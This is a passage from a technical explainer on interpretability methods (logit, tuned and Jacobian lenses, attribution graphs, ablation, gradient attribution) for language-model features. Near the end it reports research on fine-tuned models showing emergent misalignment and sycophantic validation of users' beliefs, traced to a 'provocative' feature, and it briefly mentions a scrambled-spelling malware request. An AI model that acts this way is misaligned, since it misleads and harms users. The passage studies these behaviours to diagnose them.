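| Query Lens, output list | 26.4 / 15.2 | 10.3 / 10.6 | 8.6 / 9.3 | 11.7 / 9.4 |

Query Lens improves input scores much more than output scores. Multiplying the encoder direction by the embedding matrix without any intermediate layers gave input scores of only 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, so the earlier layers strongly affect what activates a feature. On outputs, Query Lens scores higher than the logit weights in all four models, but the margins of error overlap in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B.

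All the output scores are far above chance, which would be about 0.05 per cent in GPT-2, but they are low. In Qwen, Query Lens found between two and three of the 25 tokens, compared with about two for the logit weights. The test may partly explain the low scores. A token that already ranks near the top can't rise much further, so the 25 tokens that rise furthest are mostly ones the model had given a low probability. Many of them may remain too unlikely to appear in the text.

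Including the indirect effects also makes the output lists easier to read. GPT-5-nano rated how well each list fitted a single theme, from 0 to 10. The average rose from 4.9 to 6.0 for GPT-2 and from 5.1 to 7.0 for Qwen. The Gemma models had lower scores but similar gains. Many features therefore still have no clear theme.

### When the simple list is better

Including the later layers helps most when many layers follow the feature. Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the output list at four of Gemma-3-1B's 26 layers. The middle version keeps the direct effect and each later block's response to the feature, but leaves out the blocks' responses to one another. In the two-block example, it keeps I + J₁ + J₂ and drops J₂J₁.

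| Layer | Logit weights | Single responses | Full product | Variation in the full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

At layer 7, the full product scores more than four times as high as the logit weights but still finds only about one token in 25. At layer 22, the logit weights score highest.

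The last column helps explain why. It shows how much a feature's calculated effect varies between contexts, as a share of the effect's average squared size, and would be 0 if the effect were the same everywhere. At layer 7 it is 0.89, so the average effect accounts for only 11 per cent of the squared size, and the rest depends on the text. Near the output, the later layers add little useful information about the feature but still add some of this variation.

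No single version was best for every feature. Always picking the best version for each feature would have scored 1.3 to 3.2 points higher than the best single version, depending on the layer. Lee and colleagues don't have a rule for making that choice, but their results support using ordinary logit weights for a model's last few layers.

They also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, they fitted linear maps from decoder directions in one layer to the responses of a later one, limiting each map to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Maps to the same later layer overlapped much more than maps to different layers. But they compared the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses, so the overlap shows that a layer tends to write in similar directions whichever earlier layer the feature comes from. To test what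 the layer reads, they would have to compare the row spaces.

### From the tuned lens to the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens, from 2023, was an earlier attempt to correct for the later layers. For each layer, it takes the residual stream h and learns a matrix A and a bias b so that putting Ah + b through the output matrix comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the tuned lens was no better than the logit weights for single features. They point out that the tuned lens is trained on whole residual streams, in which many features are active at once, and that a single decoder direction looks quite different. The lens's bias is also a problem, because it is the same for every feature in a layer and so contains no information about any one of them.

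*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness of the tuned lens, which tends to skip the intermediate steps of a calculation. In one two-step question put to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate concept was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. It had learned to predict the final answer from early clues, which its training rewards.

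Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses no training on predictions. For each layer, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final one:

J̄ = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data. The researchers usually stop one block before the end, because including the last block can add noise to the token lists. To read the stream at a given layer, they multiply it by J̄, apply the final normalisation and multiply by the unembedding matrix. Replacing J̄ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

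The same matrix can translate an SAE feature into tokens. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction d by J̄ and then by the unembedding matrix U gives U J̄ d. Query Lens calculates the effect U J d in individual contexts, and averaging those effects also gives U J̄ d if both methods use the same contexts and positions. The main practical difference is the amount of computation. The Jacobian lens needs a slow fit for each model, but each feature then takes only one multiplication. Fitting it to Qwen3.5-9B with 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on an Nvidia A40 graphics card, and they estimate about 110 hours for 1,000 texts.

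### Testing it against the logit lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept. The concept is always a single token that does not appear in the prompt and is not the predicted next token. The sets cover multi-step questions, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and spelling mistakes. A lens succeeds at cut-off k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer.

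The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and associations, and substantial for the rest. On the "Mars" question, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in layers before the model's midpoint it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

*J-Space* (2026) repeats the comparison on Google's much smaller Gemma-3-4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26 of 34. The Jacobian lens shows "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranks the concept first in layers 22 to 24.

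Finding a concept in the stream doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the predictions about twice as much as removing the logit lens's. They also swapped one concept's direction for another's to see whether the answer would change to match. It did so more often with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens in all three Claude models they tested.

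These tests are good evidence that J̄ corrects for some of what happens in later layers, but because they used whole residual streams, they don't directly show how well it describes single SAE features. The advantage is also limited to certain layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, all three lenses gave meaningless results, and in the last few layers they agreed. If other models are similar, the Jacobian lens would help most with features near the middle, such as feature 104194, and least with early ones, such as the "primary" feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the noisy early layers as a limitation, along with the restriction to concepts that fit in one token.

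### A failed replication on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium found that the older logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens. On 60 prompts, it ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence helped in the early layers, but not enough to change the result.

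The Jacobian lens's poor next-token prediction in the replication is no surprise, because Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had already reported that it was the worst of the three lenses on this measure in Sonnet 4.5. They consider this a strength, because they want to find concepts that the model is using but is not about to output. The replication also found that the lens did worse on each of the next five tokens, which is harder to dismiss because the lens's average includes effects on later positions.

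However, the GPT-2 tests did not check for intermediate concepts, so the main claim remains untested in those models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger and newer model. The lens may be less useful in a small model like GPT-2, where the logit lens works unusually well.

### What an average can hide

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) raises the more basic objection that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. The "primary" example shows how this could produce a misleading list. Suppose the later layer responds in half of all contexts, and add a third token, "pupil", with the unembedding vector (0.7, 0.7).

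| Context | "primary" | "school" | "pupil" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layer does not respond | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Later layer responds | 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

The feature boosts "pupil" most on average, but not in any single context. Lee and colleagues' figure of 0.89 for layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B suggests that such differences between contexts can be large. Averaging still improved the lists at that layer, so it keeps some useful information. But a token at the top of an averaged list only suggests what the feature may do in a particular text, and the obvious way to test this is to ablate the feature on that text.

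In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) ask what the average mostly consists of. They first show that if residual streams followed a multivariate normal distribution, J̄ would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the final stream from the earlier one. Real streams aren't normally distributed, and the later layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both grow with the distance to the output, which would explain why the lens fails in early layers.

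Measuring the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions showed that a few pairs accounted for most of the total. These pairs fell into two groups. In one, the two positions were the same or close together. The other involved a small number of special positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. So although the lens averages over everything the model might write later, much of what it measures is the effect on the same position or nearby ones.

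To test whether the smaller effects were mostly noise, Yan and colleagues built new lenses from selected pairs. They counted how many combinations of layer and position had an intermediate concept among the lens's top ten tokens. They also counted how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last, had the correct next token in first place.

| Pairs of positions used | Places where the concept appears | Final layers with the correct next token |
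|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping only the largest fifth of the effects improved both measures. The lens found most of the concepts when it used only effects on the same position, and also when it used only effects on other positions. The two kinds of effect therefore overlap, so Yan and colleagues could not use them to separate immediate predictions from longer-lasting concepts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues similarly report that their main findings hold when they count only effects on the current position.

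These results refine the Jacobian lens but do not refute it. They come from one model, with lenses fitted on 200 examples, and were reported as work in progress. The short horizon matters less for boosted tokens than for claims about long-term plans, because boosted tokens are meant to describe the next prediction.

### The text used to fit the lens

Unlike logit weights, a Jacobian lens depends on the texts it is averaged over, and He and colleagues found that the choice of texts can change the lens's top token. They fitted some lenses on English text and others on Chinese text, then applied them to the same residual streams from 80 prompts.

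In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens for 64 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 per cent. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 per cent with 100 texts each, and the figures were similar with 300. English and German lenses often disagreed too, so the difference in script can't fully explain the disagreement.

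On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, for example, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had taken English tokens on a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was working in English. The experiment by He and colleagues shows that such tokens can come from the lens instead.

Query Lens is probably vulnerable to the same problem, since it also uses sample texts. Lee and colleagues found that their GPT-2 lists hardly changed between three random samples, and the overlap for outputs was 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But all three samples came from the Pile, so this check resembles He and colleagues' comparison within one language.

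### Several meanings in one score

The two London tokens differ, but the reasons for their scores may be much the same. To compare such reasons, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism, which applies an SAE to the unembedding matrix itself. It represents each token's unembedding vector as

unembedding vector ≈ mean vector + sum of coefficient × readout direction

Several tokens can share a readout direction, and one token can have several. A token's logit therefore splits into one contribution for each readout direction, plus a remainder for what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

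In the prompt about a programmer who "filed a", the readout directions account for 20.43 logits of the gap between "bug" and "insect", and the remainder accounts for −0.06. The largest contributions come from directions related to software defects. On a prompt about insects, directions related to insects contribute more to the score of "bug". The residual stream aligns with different parts of the token's unembedding vector in the two contexts.

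He and colleagues tested this on 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B. For each meaning, they chose the eight readout directions that best distinguished it in training sentences. The contributions of these directions identified the meaning in new sentences with 90 per cent accuracy, averaged over the meanings. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 41 per cent. A classifier that used the whole vector reached 96 per cent, so a few directions captured most of the relevant information.

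In the same calculation, the top tokens of the English and Chinese lenses often get their largest contribution from the same readout direction, as they do for the London prompt. At that layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses had different top tokens on 51 per cent of prompts, but the largest contribution came from the same direction on 75 per cent.

One could split a feature's logit weight in the same way. If a feature boosts "bug", the readout directions might show whether it promotes the word in the sense of an insect or a software fault. However, He et al. tested whole residual streams, not SAE features. The split is also only as accurate as the reconstruction. Across six models, the readout directions reproduced 72 to 81 per cent of the tested logit differences with the right sign and an error of less than half. A newly trained set of directions recovered only 72 to 75 per cent of the tokens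 on which two earlier sets had agreed, so the exact contributions depend partly on the training run.

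## Which features produced one answer: attributing "Austin" on a single prompt

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, answers "Austin" with 98 per cent probability. A list of boosted tokens describes a feature's general effect, even when it takes later layers into account. Explaining this one answer requires knowing which features were active on this prompt and how much each contributed to the logit of "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced those contributions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to find out whether the model first identifies Texas and then recalls its capital, or simply repeats a memorised sentence.

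### Splitting one run of the model into features

The method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoders that WeightLens describes, it predicts feed-forward outputs from a few active features, but each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token.

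The transcoder makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever it failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation's scaling at the values they had in the original run. On that prompt, the substitute model then gives exactly the same logits as Haiku, and the influence of one feature on the next is linear. The results form an attribution graph. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Each connection has the value

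contribution = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

A feature's direct effect on an output token is its activation times its logit weight if it acts only through the residual stream. The graph also includes paths through attention, so a feature that is active at "Dallas" can contribute to the prediction after "is". Indirect effects appear as chains of connections through other features.

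Researchers elsewhere can now build such graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding feature circuits, and a group from five organisations has published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

### How a feature gets the label "say Austin"

Ameisen and colleagues use "say X" labels for features that mainly promote one token or category, as the "say 8" feature in Gemma-2 does. These labels are easiest to assign when a feature's boosted tokens and activating passages point to the same X. When an 18-layer research model turned the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" into an acronym, one active feature had "dag" as its most boosted token. Its activating passages had little in common except that "dag" came next in each, so the researchers labelled it "say dag".

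*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one feature behind the answer "Austin" that activates on landmarks in central Texas. Judging by the passages that activate it, it looks like a feature for local geography, but the token it boosts most is "Austin", and the researchers put it in a group called "say Austin".

A second group, "say a capital", combines several kinds of evidence:

- One feature boosts the names of various US state capitals.
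- Another mostly boosts the capitals of countries, although it activates most strongly on lists of US states and their capitals.
- A third has boosted tokens that seem unrelated, but it often activates just before a capital such as Paris, Warsaw or Canberra.

The third feature's label is the least secure because it depends on which words came next in the text. The researchers also considered each feature's connections in the graph. They chose the labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

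A feature's connections to other features can matter more than the tokens it boosts. In the acronym example, the top boosted tokens for a feature labelled "say DA_" are "ada", "da" and "adas", and "dag" is only tenth. The feature contributes to "dag" directly, but it also activates other features, including "say DAG".

A "say X" label is usually broader than the feature it describes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features from larger transcoders tended to be even more specific. This is why the researchers sort features into groups by hand. A group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so it may be large even if each member's is small.

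The "say X" features are mostly in later layers. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) examined five prompts, including some about capitals, and replaced the places or other entities they mentioned. On average, features that carried over to the new prompts were in layer 6.3 and "say X" features in layer 16.4. Arad and colleagues found a similar change with depth in Gemma-2.

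### The routes to "Austin"

Two chains of features lead to the answer "Austin". The "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of "Texas" features. Separately, features for "capital" activate the "say a capital" group. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both raise the logit of "Austin" directly, and they also activate "say Austin", which raises it further. The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin", so it includes something more like a memorised association as well as the two-step route through "Texas".

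The direct contribution of the "Texas" features to the logit leaves out their effect through "say Austin". To test how much such omissions matter, Ameisen and colleagues scored each feature's influence along all its paths to the output. This score predicted the effect of ablating a feature significantly better than the feature's direct contribution did, and also better than its activation did.

Some of these paths start several tokens before the answer. Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before that line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them there, the probability of "habit" as the final word rose from 19 to 95 per cent. An attribution that counted only features active at the last position would have missed the effect of those at the line break.

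### Comparing "Austin" with another token

Since only differences between logits affect the odds, a contribution to "Austin" matters only in comparison with another token. Suppose an SAE reads the residual stream after the last layer, and the normalisation scale ρ stays at its value for the prompt. With logit weights already divided by ρ,

logit of A − logit of B = sum over features of activation × (weight for A − weight for B) + bias + error

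The bias is the contribution of the SAE's learned offset, and the error comes from the part of the residual stream that the SAE did not reconstruct. All the numbers are invented. The last two columns show how much each source raises the logit of "Austin" relative to that of the other token.

| Source | Activation | Weight for "Austin" | Weight for "Houston" | Weight for "Sacramento" | Over "Houston" | Over "Sacramento" |
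|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| "say a capital" | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| "Texas" | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 4.2 |
| "statement of fact" | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | | | | | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Error | | | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Which features "produced" the answer depends on the alternative it is compared with. "Austin" is about 148 times as likely as "Houston" (e to the power of 5) and about 8,100 times as likely as "Sacramento". The "Texas" feature adds 2.4 to the logit of "Austin" and 3.0 to that of "Houston", so it makes "Austin" less likely relative to "Houston", but it is one of the two main reasons "Austin" is more likely than "Sacramento". The "say a capital" feature helps "Austin" only against "Houston".

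A feature can also make a token more likely mainly by lowering the logit of a competing token. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicted "basketball" with 65 per cent probability. Its basketball features raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football".

The error term can be a serious problem. The transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. On one prompt, which asked for malware in deliberately scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. They also simplify their graphs before reading them. This removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, so the remaining contributions no longer add up to the full logit.

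A feature that is off contributes zero to the sum, even if the model could answer only because that feature was off. In Haiku, features for a familiar name like Michael Jordan turn off "can't answer" features, which would therefore contribute nothing to the sum for an answer about Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name.

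### Inhibiting and swapping features

The graph describes the substitute model, which might compute the same logits as Haiku in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph on Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to −2 times its original activation and recorded how the other groups and the answer changed.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups to zero and left the other groups at 88 per cent or more of their original activation. The most likely answers became "Albany" (34 per cent) and "Sacramento" (33 per cent), so the model still predicted state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features produced words that were not capitals.

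Next, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with features for other places. They found the replacement features by running the same analysis on similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Oakland. In every case, the model named the capital of the new place.

| Replacement for "Texas" | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
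| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are the best evidence for the two-step route. The prompt still mentions Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". The results also fit the labels, since the "say a capital" features were chosen on a prompt about Texas and still led to the right kind of answer for China.

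The size of the effects is less informative. Negative activations never occur naturally, and places outside the United States needed injections four times as strong as those for other states. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Within that range, their technique fixes the changed features' effects in advance, so some changes in other features are bound to match the graph. They consider the model's final answer the most important test because it doesn't have this problem.

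These examples were also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Contributions that cancel

Adding up contributions can mislead even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose an early attention head adds 3 to the gap between "Austin" and "Houston", and a later head detects the vector the first head wrote and writes its negative. Together the heads have no effect on the answer, but their separate attributions of +3 and −3 look like strong evidence for and against "Austin".

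Ablation gives different results. Removing the early head leaves the gap unchanged because the later head then has nothing to erase, while removing the later head increases the gap by 3. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this kind of erasure in a four-layer transformer, where some attention heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. The early head may still be useful, because layers between the two can read its output before the later head removes it.

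An SAE on the final residual stream avoids this problem because the two vectors have already cancelled by the time it reads the stream. The problem arises when researchers divide a logit among components in different layers, as attribution graphs do. Checking a component's indirect effects helps, because the Jacobian product from the previous section would include the later head's response and give the early head a total effect of zero.

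### When other components compensate

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because later components may make up for what the researcher removed. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit, and ablating it causes a later head to contribute 1.4 more than before. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the ablation understates the head's direct contribution by 70 per cent.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, and they named this the "Hydra effect". Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

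They identified two mechanisms. One is erasure in reverse, in which neurons that had been cancelling part of a head's output stop doing so once the head is removed. The other is the final normalisation. In the invented example above, removing "say a capital" should reduce the gap between "Austin" and "Houston" from 5.0 to 3.8. But if removing it also shrinks ρ by 5 per cent, all the remaining contributions grow, and the gap is 3.8 / 0.95, or 4.0. The feature then appears to contribute 1.0 instead of 1.2, although no other component has changed its output.

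Haiku shows signs of compensation through attention. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The original attribution graph showed a strong connection from "Sally" features to the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that name, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They found that the model attended to "Sally" partly because of a feature there that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed this feature from the information that selected heads use to decide where to attend, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

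The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this result. They needed fewer than half as many changes when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads had been compensating, but left closer study for future work. The Dallas interventions also held attention patterns fixed, which excluded this kind of compensation. The same changes might have had weaker effects if the attention patterns had been able to adjust.

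### Causes that ablation misses

Ablating a feature can have no effect even if nothing compensates for its loss. Suppose a later component adds two features' activations and caps the sum at 1, and both activations are 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either feature is ablated alone, so neither seems to matter. Ablating both reduces the output to 0.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods that identify a cause by changing it and checking whether the outcome changes systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. Inhibiting whole groups of features, as Lindsey and colleagues did, reduces this risk if the redundant features belong to the same group, but not if one is in the "Texas" group and the other is on the shortcut from "Dallas".

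Mueller raises a related difficulty with chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, one feature can activate a second feature that changes the answer, even though the answer would have been the same without the first. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks because many paths connect any two features.

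If researchers keep only the features whose removal changes the answer, they may lose the earlier steps that explain how those features became active. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia 70M, a very small model, continues a numbered list with "4". They found a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with this feature's activation as the target instead of the difference between two logits. He found a chain that led from features for specific numbers in the first layer to features for sequences of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences. Attribution graphs can include such steps because every feature in them is also a target, but this makes them much larger.

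### Attribution by gradient

Testing features one at a time is also slow. OpenAI researchers often use SAEs with 2 million features, which they call latents, so ablating each one separately would take 2 million runs of the model per prompt. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) estimate the effects of all these ablations from a single gradient.

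Their target is a whole completion rather than one token. Let L be the model's log-loss on a completion, which is high when the completion is improbable. At each token of the prompt, a is the vector of activations at a middle layer, ā is the average of such vectors over many prompts, and d is a feature's decoder direction. The gradient g gives the rate at which L changes with each coordinate of a. If the component of a along d returned to its average value, L would rise by approximately

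attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The first factor measures how much the direction could change the loss, and the second measures how far the prompt has moved the activations along that direction. The attribution is large and positive if the direction was unusually active and made the completion more likely. It includes indirect effects because the gradient passes through all the later layers. The researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens.

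The formula uses the projection of a onto d and leaves out the SAE's encoder. This projection can be large even where the SAE would leave the feature off, for example because another active feature points in a similar direction. The attribution therefore reflects the direction more than the feature.

Like the Jacobian product, the formula is a first-order estimate and can fail for large changes. In the example with x and y, the output is at its maximum, so a slight reduction in either activation changes nothing. Both gradients are zero, and the method misses both features, as ablation does. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention a possible refinement called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual activations. If x and y rose together from 0 to 1, each would have a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second.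 Each would receive an attribution of 0.5, so together they would account for the whole output.

### Comparing two completions

Many features make any sensible answer more likely, so the researchers take two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour they want to explain and one without it. They subtract the second attribution from the first. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, because the model reads the prompt before it writes either completion. Only the gradients differ:

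difference in attribution = −((g for the first − g for the second) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

This has the same form as the comparison between "Austin" and "Houston", where an activation multiplies the difference between two weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the projection is 4 above average and that g · d is −0.2 for the first completion and 0.1 for the second. The attributions are then 0.8 and −0.4, which differ by 1.2. If L is the total loss over a completion, returning the direction to its average would divide the odds of the first completion against the second by about 3.3.

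Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more generally, which is called emergent misalignment. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They averaged the differences over 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second, then selected the 100 features with the largest averages.

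For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between each misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with every feature in both sets and had GPT-5 grade the resulting text. In both cases, the set chosen by attribution contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and its features had a larger effect on average.

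This result favours attribution, but attribution also compares completions from a single model, while the other method compares two models. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement comes from the gradient. Needing only one model is a practical advantage, since a suitable aligned version may not exist.

Steering also tests attribution only indirectly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a gradient alone finds features that could cause a completion, while attribution is meant to find features that were active and did cause it. Successful steering shows only that a feature could cause the completion. A more direct check would be to ablate the selected features on the original prompts and measure how much the odds of the original completions change.

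### A feature behind both behaviours

The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both models. Steering with it also had the strongest effect in both cases, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent.

To interpret the feature, the researchers listed the tokens whose unembedding vectors had the highest cosine similarity with its direction. Unlike ordinary logit weights, cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a token's vector. The list included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil". GPT-5 described the passages that most activated the feature as long-form political argument, and the text produced by steering with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Its boosted tokens matched the steered text more closely than its activating passages did, and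 someone who had read only those passages would probably have labelled it "political commentary".
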